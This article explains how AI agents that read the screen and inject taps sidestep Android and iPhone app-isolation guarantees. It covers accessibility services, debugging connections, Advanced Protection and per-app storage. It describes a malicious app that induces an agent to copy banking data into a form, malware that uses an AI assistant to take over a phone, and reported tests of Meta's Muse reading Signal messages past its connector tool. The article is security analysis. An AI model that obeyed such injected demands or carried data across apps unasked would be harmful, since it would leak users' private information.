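# Which app-isolation guarantees an AI agent bypasses when it reads the screen and injects input

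## What app isolation promises, and how a computer-use agent works

App isolation is the set of operating-system rules that stop one app from reading or controlling another. For example, a flashlight app cannot open a banking app's statements or press its "Transfer" button, even though both run on the same person's phone. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a phone or computer by reading the screen and sending taps, clicks and keystrokes. It uses apps through their interfaces, as their owner does, and can carry information from one app to another while every isolation rule stays in force.

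### How the system tells apps apart

Android isolates apps using a method from Linux, the system it is built on, which traditionally uses numbered user accounts to separate people who share a machine. Android gives each app its own user ID, as the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains, and runs it in its own process, a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then separates two apps much as it would separate two people using one computer.

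According to *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), apps on a phone with one owner receive IDs between 10000 and 19999, and each ID has a private directory. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel checks the process's ID against the file's owner and permission settings. For apps built for Android 9 or newer, SELinux, a policy system enforced by the kernel, also confines each app separately, so an app can no longer make its files accessible to every other app.

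iPhones get to the same place by another road. All third-party apps there run as a single user, "mobile", so a user ID cannot separate them. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* describes a sandbox instead, which keeps each app out of other apps' files and gives it a home directory at a random location. An app that needs anything else must go through services that the system provides. Access to user information, and to features such as iCloud, depends on entitlements: labels inside the app's digital signature, which the app cannot alter afterwards.

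App isolation promises that other apps can neither read an app's data nor make it act. The Android Open Source Project illustrates both with an app A that tries to read app B's data or dial the phone without permission. Either attempt fails because A lacks the privileges.

Neither promise forbids sharing. Under Android's rule, as Mayrhofer and colleagues describe it, the user, the developer and the platform must all agree to an action, and any one of them can veto it. When someone shares a photo between two apps, the user picks the receiving app, the first developer's code offers the photo, the second developer's code accepts it, and the system hands over only that item. The developer of an app therefore has a say in what leaves it. Desktop systems traditionally run programs with all of the user's authority, but Android does not treat an app as a fully authorised agent of its user. It limits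 apps' authority so that nobody can trick a user into giving one app full access to all the others.

### Checks on the caller, not on the data

Most of these checks depend on the identity of the process that makes the request. For example, when an app requests the phone's position, the location service checks whether the requesting user ID holds the location permission, and then answers or refuses. If the app then displays the coordinates on the screen, the location permission doesn't control who reads them.

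Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AOHP* that permission mechanisms guard the boundaries of apps but do not track sensitive data through an agent's context and tool calls. AOHP is a modified Android that adds safeguards ordinary app permissions lack, including a check on where data goes. It replaces a home address or card number with a placeholder before the agent reads it. It also attaches a marker that follows the real value through copying and transformation, and it checks that marker before anything displays, stores or transmits the value.

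Android's designers considered the threat of one app reading content from another app's interface or injecting input events into it. Both appear in the threat list in Mayrhofer and colleagues. A computer-use agent needs both abilities. On an Android phone, it can gain them through an accessibility service, a kind of program that Android Developers' *AccessibilityService* reserves for assisting users with disabilities, or through the system's debugging interface, which lets a connected PC control the phone.

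### One turn of the loop

Computer-use agents observe, decide, act, and then observe again. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision step as a policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). At step t the model picks an action aₜ, given the state it has kept from earlier steps (hₜ), what it now observes (oₜ), the user's goal g and any constraints c. The term that matters for app isolation is hₜ, because it carries text from an app the agent has left into the one it is now operating. The checks described so far do not apply to hₜ.

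An agent can observe the screen through a screenshot or through the accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons, labels and text that an app exposes to assistive software. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, sort phone agents by which of these they use. Agents that use screenshots typically specify actions by screen coordinates, agents that use the tree select an element in it, and hybrids combine the two approaches.

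In the Android agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, software on a PC fetches a screenshot from the phone through the debugging interface and draws a numbered box around each element that can be tapped. It sends the image to a vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text), along with the task and the actions so far. The model returns a short structured instruction, such as tapping element 3 or entering the word "hello". The PC software converts this into touch coordinates or characters and sends them to the phone. The display changes, and the software fetches a new screenshot. The loop stops when the model marks the task as complete, an unrecoverable error occurs, or the agent reaches its step limit.

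The model requests actions, and other software performs them on the device. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for using its Claude models to control a desktop, describes how this works. Claude returns a request, such as a left click at pixel (512, 742), and the developer's application carries it out and sends back the result. A request to type contains only the text, which goes to whatever field has keyboard focus at that moment. Claude can also return several actions in one batch, such as a click, some typing and a fresh screenshot. Because one batch can complete a multi-step operation, Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put that confirmation before each action.

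The agent acts through input injection, in which software produces taps, clicks or keystrokes that an app receives as if a person had made them. An injected tap carries little information beyond its position. In *Who Asked for My Data?*, a study of agents on Android, iOS and Huawei's HarmonyOS, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) divide what agents do into perceiving the interface, opening apps, operating controls and entering content. Pressing an app's icon counts as opening, pressing "Save" as operating, and pressing the digits of a keypad as entering content, but the phone receives all three as taps.

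The agent chooses each tap from an earlier screenshot, so a dialog that appears in between can receive a tap meant for something else. Chen and colleagues also distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system uses to carry it out. When an agent taps "Send" in a chat app, the chat app sends the message with its own permissions.

### An appointment, from a health app to a chat app

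Suppose the owner of an Android phone tells an agent to let Sam know when the cardiology appointment is. The health app has user ID 10142 and the chat app has 10187. The agent takes a screenshot of the home screen and taps the health app's icon. The health app reads its own database and displays "Cardiology, 14 January, 10:20". The agent takes another screenshot, which adds the date and time to the model's context, the text and images it works from. The agent then opens the chat app, taps Sam's name, types the appointment into the message field and taps "Send".

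| Check | Did it run? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May process 10142 open the health app's database? | Ran | Passed, since the health app owns the file |
| May process 10187 open the chat app's files? | Ran | Passed, since the chat app owns them |
| May the chat app use the network? | Ran | Passed |
| May the agent read the screen and inject input? | Ran when the user set the agent up | Passed, since the user had agreed |
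| May process 10187 open the health app's database? | Never fired | The chat app made no such request |
| Does the chat app hold a permission for health data? | Never fired | The chat app received typed text and requested no records |
| Do the user and both developers agree to a share? | Never fired | The health app offered nothing for sharing |
| May the chat app read the clipboard? | Never fired | The agent typed the text and did not paste it |

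Every check that ran returned the correct result, but the chat app now holds a fact from the health app's database, which only the health app opened. Wu and colleagues call this agent-mediated data reconstruction, in which the agent reads data in one app, retains it while switching, and enters it in another. If the model runs on a remote server, the screenshot showing the appointment was also sent there.

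Sending the appointment to Sam does not seem to breach isolation, since the user could have read it and typed it to Sam by hand. This is a reason not to describe the sandbox as broken. But the same kinds of taps and keystrokes can serve a request that the user never made. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the user wants only the status of a refund. A malicious shopping app displays a demand for "refund account verification", and the agent goes to the banking app, reads the card number and the balance, and types them into the shopping app's form. The user's instruction covered the message to Sam but not this transfer, and none of the checks in the table takes the user's instruction as an input.

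### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that was allowed to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one to use for each file. An agent has a similar problem on a larger scale, because it can operate many apps for the user and takes in text from all of them. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), which examines apps that run inside the ChatGPT chatbot, traces the weakness to the model's context. Android separates apps by user ID, and Apple by sandbox and entitlements, but the context has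 no partition between apps and no record of which app contributed what. The same should be true of a screen-reading agent that keeps everything in one running context, however well the phone separates the apps.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in distinction between data and instructions. The agent is a confused deputy in the refund example. In the cardiology appointment example it is still a deputy, but not a confused one, because the person who gave the order had every right to the data.

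### Three questions and four verdicts

App isolation consists of separate guarantees, and we can infer little about an agent's effect on one from its effect on another. The guarantees differ in what they check, whether the agent's route is subject to that check, and what remains out of the agent's reach.

"Route" here means the screen and injected input, and nothing else. The restriction matters because many agents have other tools too. Anthropic notes that Claude typically uses a command line and a text editor alongside computer use, and an agent that opens files from a command line runs straight into the kernel's file checks. For the screen-and-input route, the answers lead to one of four verdicts:

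- A guarantee *holds* if its check lies on the agent's route and stops the agent, or if the thing it protects never appears on the screen and no control there reaches it.
- It is *sidestepped* if the check still works but does not cover the route that the agent takes. The appointment got out of the health app in this way.
- It *depends on the app opting in* if the system can block the agent, but only where the app's developer has switched the protection on. An example is the secure window, an app screen that the app has asked the system to leave out of screenshots and recordings.
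- It *depends on the user's consent* if the system blocks the agent until the user agrees, and lets it through from then on. Reading other apps through an accessibility service belongs here.

An agent can bypass an isolation guarantee for some of an app's data but not all of it. Wu and colleagues note that records in an app's internal database remain inaccessible to the agent if they never appear in the interface. The agent can therefore get around the health app's private storage to read the appointment, but it can't read parts of the medical file that the app never displays.

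## How an agent gains screen and input access on a phone

Android offers several ways to read other apps' screens and act in them. They differ considerably in how much access they give and who must approve it.

| Route | What it can read | What it can do in other apps | What opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility service | Text and controls of the app on display, and screenshots | Tap, scroll, type | A switch in Settings, then a warning dialog |
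| Screen-capture consent | Images of one app or of the whole screen | Nothing | A system dialog for each session |
| Notification access | Notifications from other apps | Dismiss notifications, press their buttons, send replies | A switch in Settings |
| Debugging connection | Screenshots and the accessibility tree | Tap and type, and also install apps and grant permissions | Developer settings, then approval of the computer |
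| Built-in assistant | The apps that the user has approved | Operate those apps | Preinstallation by the phone's maker, then a dialog for each app |

### The accessibility service

A screen reader needs access to what every app displays to speak it aloud, and a voice-control program has to press buttons in other companies' apps. Strict isolation would prevent both, so Android makes an exception for them.

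*How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility* (Kalysch, Bove and Müller, 2018) describes how accessibility services are an exception to Android's usual isolation of app windows. Normally each app has its own token for dealing with windows through Binder, the part of the kernel that carries messages between Android processes, and only certain system apps can reach windows they do not own. An accessibility service registers with the system for particular kinds of event, such as a change of text in a field. When such an event occurs in any app, Android forwards it to the service, along with the text on display and the interface element that produced it. The service can also query the elements on the screen, tap them, scroll, and write into text fields, all from the background with no window of its own.

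Through an accessibility service, an agent can receive "Cardiology, 14 January, 10:20" as text, without having to recognise the characters in an image. Since Android 11, the service can also take screenshots, so an agent that works from images needs no further permission. The user can't limit consent to particular apps. Someone who switches on the service so that an agent can order groceries also gives the agent access to their banking app, except for any views that the bank's developers have marked as sensitive.

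Kalysch and colleagues tested how well Android's sandbox protects apps while an accessibility service is running. They assumed an uncompromised phone and a malicious app with no special privileges, then wrote three attacks and tried them on the 1,100 most downloaded apps in Google's Play Store, using Android 6.0 to 8.1. At least one attack worked on 99.25% of the apps, and all three worked on 90.21%.

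One of the leaks they found came from the way Android displays passwords. Android replaces the characters with bullets, both on the screen and in what it sends to accessibility services. But it shows the latest character for 1.5 seconds so that the user can check it, and the events sent during that time contain the character in plain text. A service that listens throughout therefore receives the whole password, one character at a time. This worked even on the phone's lock screen.

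These percentages are eight years old and measure exposure to an attacker, not what a well-meaning agent does today. Still, much of what Kalysch and colleagues reported was not a bug in the usual sense. Of the seven reports they sent to Google, it marked three as "won't fix" and gave the other four a low severity or none, and it regarded some of the behaviour as intended.

Android allows only the user to activate a newly installed keyboard, because a malicious keyboard could record everything typed on it. Apps can't activate one programmatically, but an accessibility service can open the settings page and perform the same taps as the user would, so the restriction gives little protection against software with that access.

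### Screen capture and notifications

To record the display, an app requests a capture session from Android, and the system shows its own consent dialog. If the user agrees, the app receives a stream of images in which secure windows appear black. From Android 14 on, the user can share a single app instead of the whole screen, and the app must request consent again for each new session.

This consent only lets an assistant see the screen, so the assistant can tell the user which button to press but cannot press it. To act, it also needs one of the other routes, and an accessibility service would already give it access to the screen. Screen capture alone therefore makes sense mainly for assistants that only give advice.

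Notification access lets an app read less, but it still allows some actions. Once the user turns it on in Settings, an app receives the notifications that other apps post, including the sender, the text and any buttons. It can press those buttons and, if a chat notification has a reply field, send a reply. So if Sam wrote to ask about the cardiology appointment, an agent could read the question and answer it without opening the chat app. It could not look up the date from notifications unless the health app had posted a reminder. Since Android 15, the system has withheld one-time login codes from most apps with notification access, which removes one of the more dangerous things an agent could read there.

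### A debugging connection

The Android Debug Bridge (ADB), which developers use to test their apps, lets a computer send commands to a phone. The phone's owner must first reveal a hidden settings menu, turn on debugging and approve that computer. Commands then run on the phone under an identity called "shell", which is allowed to take screenshots, export the accessibility tree and inject taps and text. The PC-driven agents in Zhang and colleagues' study use this connection.

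An agent with an ADB connection can do considerably more than read the screen and inject input, because the shell identity can also install apps and grant many permissions without an on-screen prompt. The main protection is probably that few people outside software development will ever turn ADB on.

Android can also pair without a cable, over Wi-Fi, using a six-digit code displayed on the phone. RatHat, malware that the security company Zimperium analysed in September 2026, exploits this. According to The News International's *New Android malware uses AI to take over your phone* (2026), it persuades the victim to enable its accessibility service and uses an AI assistant to choose where to tap. It then turns on wireless debugging, reads the code off the screen and pairs with the phone it is already running on. RatHat needs the same access as a legitimate agent, so Android can't tell them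 apart by the permission they hold.

### The assistant that comes with the phone

A phone maker can let its own assistant control apps in a way unavailable to other developers. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a framework that lets an assistant app preloaded by the manufacturer launch other installed apps and operate them in a controlled environment. The first time the assistant tries to interact with an app, the system displays a permission dialog. If the user agrees, the assistant can carry out multi-step tasks in that app.

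With Computer Control, the user approves each app separately, whereas the accessibility service needs only one approval for all apps. This gives the user more control. They can, for example, let the assistant use a food-delivery app but not a banking app. But once the user has approved both a health app and a chat app, the approval dialogs don't limit what information the assistant can carry from one to the other.

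In May 2026 Google presented Gemini Intelligence, a set of features for its assistant, Gemini, that are built into Android itself. *Gemini Wants To Take Over Your Android Phone* (Kashif, 2026) describes Gemini looking at a picture in the gallery, searching Gmail for a course syllabus, and filling a shopping cart at eBay or Amazon with the books on it. This single request involves three apps and two transfers of information. When Kashif wrote in June, Google had not yet released the features and planned to begin with the Galaxy S26 and Pixel 10 phones. Google had said that most of them would be opt-in, but Kashif expected a feature in the operating system to be harder to get rid of than an app.

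As of July 2026, such an agent could work in the background only while the phone was unlocked, but TuttoAndroid's *Android 17 QPR2 nasconde indizi su nuove capacità degli agenti IA* (2026) reported signs of a change that month. The first beta of QPR2, the second quarterly update to Android 17, contained text for a feature called "Screen automation", which would let trusted apps see and operate the apps that the user has allowed "even if the screen is locked". The user would enter a PIN to pair the trusted app with the device. A second feature, "Proactive assistance", would use what is on an app's screen to make suggestions. Nerd's Chalk first reported the text, and Android Authority later found it too.

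If Google releases this, it will change a basic function of the lock screen, which has so far blocked both the on-screen agent and whoever is holding the phone. The PIN would show that the owner agreed when the pairing was set up, but not that the owner is present when the agent acts. However, text in a beta is weak evidence about a finished product, and TuttoAndroid could not determine which kinds of device the feature was meant for.

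Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, found that a later beta added an "Agents" page to the privacy controls in Settings. According to its description, the page lists "agents that can access info or take actions within apps". This wording suggests the list will include other companies' agents as well as Google's. The list was empty on Mehta and AssembleDebug's phone. Google had also promised to add an indicator called Android Halo later in 2026. It would appear when an agent is working in the background, much as existing indicators show that the camera or microphone is on.

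It isn't clear that any of this has reached users. Bonggolto (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 is here*, reported the release of the finished update on 10 November. Google's summary of the December release, in Kilburn (2026), *4 new updates in the Android 17 December release*, lists custom colours, voice broadcasting over Auracast (a Bluetooth audio system) and security tools, but doesn't mention a page for agents or control of locked phones. The safest reading is only that both were in preparation during the summer.

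### The gates on the accessibility service

For a developer who does not make phones, the accessibility service is the main way to build an agent that runs on the phone itself. Google has spent years making the service harder to switch on.

An app cannot get accessibility access through a one-tap prompt, as it can for location. It can open the right settings page, but the user has to select the service, turn on its switch, and accept a dialog that lists what the service can do. Kalysch and colleagues thought the dialog misleading. If a service requested the ability to filter key events, the dialog warned that the service could observe typed text, including card numbers and passwords. A service that instead subscribed to every type of accessibility event had effectively the same power, but the warning did not appear. As a result, the dialog for TalkBack, Google's screen reader, looked more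 alarming than the one for the researchers' test service, which could do more.

Before Android 8, a malicious app could also cover the settings page with a false image, so that users activated the service while thinking they were pressing something else. Android 8 removed such overlays during the last step of activation. After that change, Kalysch and colleagues knew of no other way for attackers to get the service activated than to persuade the user to do it.

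Google's later measures are mostly meant to stop attackers from persuading users to grant accessibility access. The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026) describes measures including a block on sideloaded apps, meaning apps from outside an official store, enabling accessibility services. Android also stops users from granting accessibility permissions during a phone call, when a scammer might be talking them through the steps. Users can still lift the block on sideloaded apps from the app's information page. RatHat is sideloaded and still depends on the accessibility service, so its makers evidently expect some victims to lift the block.

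The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that Google counts only screen readers, switch-based input, voice-based input and Braille access as accessibility tools. Google expressly excludes assistants and automation tools, along with password managers, antivirus software, monitoring apps, cleaners and launchers (apps that replace the home screen). A general-purpose computer-use agent is an assistant or an automation tool on any ordinary reading, even when its user is disabled. An app outside the definition can still run an accessibility service on a phone with default settings, but not under Android 17's strictest setting.

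### Advanced Protection in Android 17

Advanced Protection, an optional mode introduced with Android 16, turns on a group of strong security settings with one switch. Google designed it for people who face targeted attacks, such as journalists and elected officials, and for anyone else who wants it. In Android 17, it also restricts accessibility services to verified apps in the accessibility-tool category. Google announced this restriction on 1 October in *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* (Lee, 2026), which says that it closes off "a major avenue of attack" while preserving assistive technology. The article lists the restriction as available on Android 17 devices generally, so unlike the Agents page, it has certainly shipped.

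When the user turns on Advanced Protection, Android revokes the accessibility permission of every app outside the category, and the user cannot grant it while the mode is active. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* describes a test with dynamicSpot, an app that displays floating pop-ups around the camera. The testers could not give dynamicSpot the permission on a Pixel 9a running the beta, but they could on a Pixel 10 Pro running Android 16 with Advanced Protection on.

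An agent that relies on an accessibility service would be refused in the same way. The restriction that Lee describes applies only to the accessibility service, so an assistant that works through Computer Control should be unaffected. Advanced Protection also has a USB setting to protect against a stranger with a cable, but it only makes a locked phone default to charging when someone plugs in a new cable. Existing connections continue after the screen locks, and an owner who connects an unlocked phone to a PC can still run an agent through ADB.

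One objection to the rule is that it harms legitimate apps. Many useful apps adopted the accessibility service because Android gave them no other way to do their job. heise online's *Android 17* warned that launchers, automation tools and customisation apps might become useless in this mode. Google faced the same complaint after it planned, in November 2017, to make developers explain how their use of the service helped disabled people or risk removal from the Play Store. According to Kalysch and colleagues, a public outcry over password managers and anti-theft apps cut the plan short.

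This time, Google applies the rule only in a mode that people choose to turn on. Android Authority found that reasonable, since users can choose between the protection and the apps. Previously, users who wanted to drop one restriction generally had to give up the whole mode. Google made the mode more flexible in December 2026. Lee and Farafonova (2026), in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*, announced that users can pause Advanced Protection for three hours, after which it turns back on automatically. Google also moved some settings, including the one for USB, into a group of "expert features" that users select individually. Keverenge (2026), in *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection and pause it*, expects the changes to make the mode more practical for everyday use.

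The accessibility restriction is not among the settings that Google moved. A user who wants both the mode and an accessibility-based agent is therefore left with the pause, which should allow up to three hours of work before Android revokes the permission again. That may do for an occasional errand. It won't do for an agent that is supposed to be available all day. Password managers are better off, because since Android 8 they have had a dedicated autofill service and no longer need accessibility for most of their work. Independent agents have no such substitute, and here the objection seems strongest to me​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

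: in this mode the phone maker's own assistant keeps a way in that its competitors lose.

### iPhones

Apple supplies the iPhone's screen reader, voice control and switch control itself, and has never given outside developers an equivalent of the accessibility route for reading another app's controls or tapping in it. An iPhone app cannot read other apps' notifications either. Without these interfaces, an app cannot read or operate another app's screen, and the sandbox and entitlements also keep it out of the other app's files.

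Screen broadcasting is a partial exception. An iPhone app can offer to broadcast the screen, and if the user starts the broadcast, a component of that app receives images of whatever the phone displays, including other apps. As with screen capture on Android, this lets an assistant watch and advise, but it can't press anything. The guarantee that apps cannot operate one another therefore holds against an agent that runs as an ordinary iPhone app, but the agent can see other apps if the user consents.

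An agent running on a computer can do more than one running on the iPhone itself. Apple's testing tools let a Mac read the interface of iPhone apps and tap in them, once the owner has switched on Developer Mode and trusted the computer. Research agents for iPhones generally work through such tools. Since 2024, iPhone Mirroring has also let a Mac display an iPhone in a window and control it with mouse and keyboard. An agent that already controls the Mac could in principle operate the phone through that window. The Mac's consent requirements for screen recording and input would then be the main barrier, because the phone's own isolation would hardly restrict the agent.

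Because Siri is part of the system, it can see more than any outside app. Since iOS 18.2, released in December 2024, it can send a screenshot to ChatGPT when the user asks about something on the screen and approves the transfer. In June 2024 Apple announced a more ambitious version with what it called onscreen awareness. It was meant to let a user who receives a friend's new address in a message tell Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. Apple postponed that version in March 2025.

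In the announced design, Siri was to operate other apps through App Intents, which are actions that an app's developer has written and declared to the system, such as "create a note" or "send this photo". This gives the developer some control over what Siri can do in the app, much as Android's rule for sharing requires the developer's agreement. A computer-use agent that taps the screen can instead use any button the app displays, whether or not the developer meant software to press it.

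## Per-app storage containers

An accessibility service lets an agent read and operate every app on an Android phone, but it does not let the agent open those apps' files. Each app keeps its files in a storage container, a private area that the system blocks all other apps from opening, including the agent.

### From the file request to the refusal

In the appointment example, the health app had user ID 10142. Suppose the agent is an app on the same phone, with user ID 10203, and its code tries to open the health app's database directly.

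1. The agent's process cannot read the phone's storage chip itself. It makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and names the file it wants.
2. The kernel looks up the user ID of the calling process in its own records. The process has no way to supply a different one.
3. The kernel follows the file's path folder by folder. At the health app's home directory it finds the owner, 10142, and the permission setting, 700. The digits apply to the owner, the owner's group and everyone else, in that order. A 7 allows reading, writing and entering the directory, and a 0 allows nothing.
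4. Since 10203 is neither the owner nor in the owner's group, the last 0 applies. The kernel returns the error "permission denied", and the agent receives none of the file.

According to the Android Open Source Project, the default permissions on an app's data directory were looser, at 751, for apps built for versions before Android 7. The final 1 let other apps enter the directory without listing its contents, so an app could read a file there if it knew the file's name and the file's own permissions allowed it.

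SELinux adds a separate check. Every object in the kernel has a security label, and a system-wide policy specifies what each process may do to it, according to the notes on Android from Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. A request has to pass both checks. Android's *9.2. UID and Process Isolation*, part of the requirements for Android devices, obliges phone makers to support a separate user ID and process for each app.

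On an iPhone, the sandbox blocks an app from reading another app's files. Apple later added a second barrier called Data Vault. According to Apple's *Protecting app access to user data*, Data Vault has covered the data of all third-party apps since iOS 13.4 and helps keep out even unsandboxed processes.

The access an agent gains on Android doesn't normally extend to other apps' private files. An accessibility service can read other apps' text and buttons, but it runs under its own app's user ID, so it doesn't get their file permissions. The debugging connection runs as the "shell" user, which doesn't own those files either. It can act as another app only if the developer built that app for debugging, which is rarely true of an app from a store.

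### Shared storage

Android also has a shared area outside the containers for photos, videos, downloads and other files that several apps may need. An app can ask the user for "all-files access", which Android's *Manage all files on a storage device* describes as intended for file managers, antivirus apps and similar tools. This permission lets the app read and write everything in shared storage, but not the directories that belong to other apps. If the health app saves a PDF of test results to the Downloads folder, a file manager with all-files access can read the PDF but not the database in the health app's container.

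Besides its internal directory, an Android app can have a directory on external storage, which may be an SD card or part of the built-in memory. Android's *Access app-specific files* notes that on Android 9 and earlier, any app with the storage permission could read other apps' external directories. Android 10 introduced scoped storage, which blocks this access.

An agent can also leak data by saving it in shared storage. Zhang and colleagues list shared storage among the weaknesses that attacks on third-party phone agents exploit, because several apps can access it. If an agent saved its screenshots there, apps that cannot open a bank app's files could still see a picture of someone's bank balance.

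### What the app shows and what it never shows

The container protects an app's files, but the app copies data from them whenever it draws a screen. How much an agent can get therefore depends on what the app displays.

| Data | Examples | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen now | The appointment, the latest messages in a chat | Take a screenshot or read the accessibility tree |
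| Shown after some navigation | Last year's test results, messages from three years ago | Tap, scroll or search, then read |
| Never shown | Encryption keys, login tokens, the internal database as a file | Nothing it does on the screen will help |

*PriMobiBench* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks, notes that phone agents continuously capture the screen, which often shows more data than the task requires. An agent that opens a chat app to write to Sam may first see the list of recent chats, and the names of other people and the opening words of their messages then enter the model's context.

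An app can show slightly more to an agent that uses the accessibility tree than to a person looking at the phone. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of attacks on Android agents through the tree, cites earlier work on interface elements whose accessibility labels reveal more than their function requires.

Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent would carry displayed data out of a container. They built a source app that kept records with known values in private storage and displayed them normally, as a banking app would. A malicious app then withheld the answer to the user's question until the agent fetched one of these records. The researchers counted a run as successful only if the log showed that the agent had read the record and entered it, and that the malicious app had received the right value. The attack succeeded in 466 of 500 runs (93.2%), although the malicious app never had access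 to the source app's files.

These 500 runs cover only one scenario on each of three platforms, repeated with different agents and models. The researchers also wrote both apps, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often people lose data in practice. But it is good evidence that the container does nothing to stop the transfer. Runs failed only because the agent refused or did not finish.

Data that the app never shows, such as a login token, is safer. A server gives the app this string after the user signs in, and the app then sends it with each request in place of the password. Someone who copied the token could often use the account from another device until the token expired or the server revoked it, but an agent limited to the screen can't copy it. If the user switches off the agent's access, the agent keeps what it has already read but can't get more.

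The container keeps the agent from stealing an app's credentials, but the agent can still use them, without seeing them, through the app's buttons. When it taps "Send" in a chat app, the app uses its own token to contact the server and its own keys to encrypt the message.

Apps can display even keys and passwords. Password managers have a button that reveals a stored password. An authenticator app, which generates login codes, may display its secret keys as a QR code so that the owner can move them to a new phone. When a developer adds a screen like this, a secret that was never shown can be reached through navigation, though the operating system's file checks don't change. A developer who wants to keep a secret from agents should check every settings page and recovery screen for it.

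### Sharing, export and backup

Many apps have share or export features that copy data more efficiently than reading the screen, and an agent only has to find the button to use them. A notes app can share a note, a chat app may export a conversation as a text file, and a health app may produce a full report for a doctor.

File-sharing functions leave the container technically intact. An Android developer can use FileProvider to give another app read access to a single file without exposing the rest of the directory. But the developer presumably expected a person to choose the file and the recipient, and the agent now makes both choices.

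Wu and colleagues also tested this route with app-specific data. The malicious app received the record in 450 of 500 runs, slightly less often than when the agents typed the data in themselves. But sharing can expose more data than typing, because a shared item can include things the agent never looked at, while an agent can type only what it has observed. In one of their examples, a note sent from Google Keep could carry an itinerary, addresses and contact details to another app in a single operation.

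If the agent exports a conversation to shared storage, the file stays there after the task ends, and any app with all-files access can read it. An encrypted backup is less of a problem because opening it requires the passphrase. But if the app displays the passphrase during setup, an agent doing the setup can read it.

### Reading a chat history of 20,000 messages

Suppose a chat contains 20,000 messages, about what two people would exchange in three years at 18 messages a day. The phone shows 10 messages at a time. Each scroll brings up 8 new messages and keeps 2 old ones in view, so that the agent doesn't miss any. After the first screen, the agent needs (20,000 − 10) ÷ 8 scrolls, which rounds up to 2,499.

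The time depends on how long each scroll takes. Wu and colleagues limited their runs to 30 steps and 600 seconds, which allows an average of 20 seconds per step. The table uses this limit as a slow pace, though it is not a measured speed. The other speeds in the table are assumptions.

| Method | Time per step | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model examines each screen, slow pace | 20 seconds | 2,499 | 13 hours 53 minutes |
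| Model examines each screen, faster pace | 5 seconds | 2,499 | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Script scrolls and saves the text, without calling the model | 1 second | 2,499 | 42 minutes |
| Agent uses the app's export function, slow pace | 20 seconds | 5 | 1 minute 40 seconds |

With a limit of 30 steps, an agent that only scrolled would read 250 messages, or 1.25% of the chat. Copying the database file would be far quicker than any of these methods. At 500 bytes per message, the file would be about 10 megabytes, which a phone can copy in well under a second.

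So the container still partly protects the history as a whole. An agent is unlikely to copy all of it during a short task, and the owner would probably notice a phone that scrolled by itself for hours. Any step limit set by the agent's developer also helps. This protection weakens if the agent can work in the background or overnight, and it disappears if the app has an export button.

Slowness does very little to protect individual facts. A card number or a diagnosis fits on one screen, and the agent can search for it instead of scrolling through three years of messages. Opening the chat app's search function, typing "password" and reading the results might take four steps, or 80 seconds at the slow pace. Most people have more to fear from a leak of a few particular messages than from a leak of all 20,000, so I would not rely on slowness to protect anything sensitive.

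### The Reuters tests of Muse

In November 2026, Reuters tested whether Muse, an AI agent Meta had launched in September, could access messages in Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app. Muse had already passed 10 million downloads. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) traces the tests to a Meta employee who used Muse on her own phone and unexpectedly received a reminder to answer a Signal message from her sister. She wrote in an internal post that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that he had found that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android.

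Reuters described the incident to staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI on society, and worked with them to reproduce it. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems. Meta provides a "Connector" tool for linking apps to Muse, but on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, Muse bypassed it and retrieved the text using permissions from its initial setup. It used its access to notifications on Android, and the accessibility and screenshot tools together on the Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*).

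On Android, Muse received message text from Signal's notifications, without reading the screen or needing to open Signal. Muse should get only messages that appear in notifications this way, so it would not get the three-year history in the example above. Setting Signal to hide message text in notifications should block this route. The Mac result is the relevant one for screen-reading agents, because there Muse could use what Signal displayed in its window.

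Muse did not have to open Signal's message database or break its encryption in either case. End-to-end encryption protects a message on its way between two devices, and the recipient's app has to decrypt it before anyone can read it. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, had warned about this a year earlier in an interview with Nolan (2025), *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*. She said that an agent would need access to a user's Signal contacts and messages, and called that access "an attack vector".

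Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and told Reuters that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Meta described these permissions in more detail in *‘This seems like an extreme privacy violation.’* (Ma, 2026). Android users must opt in to notification access, which Meta pointed out is not specific to Muse. Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice again in the system's settings. Meta also said that its employees and the public use different versions of Muse.

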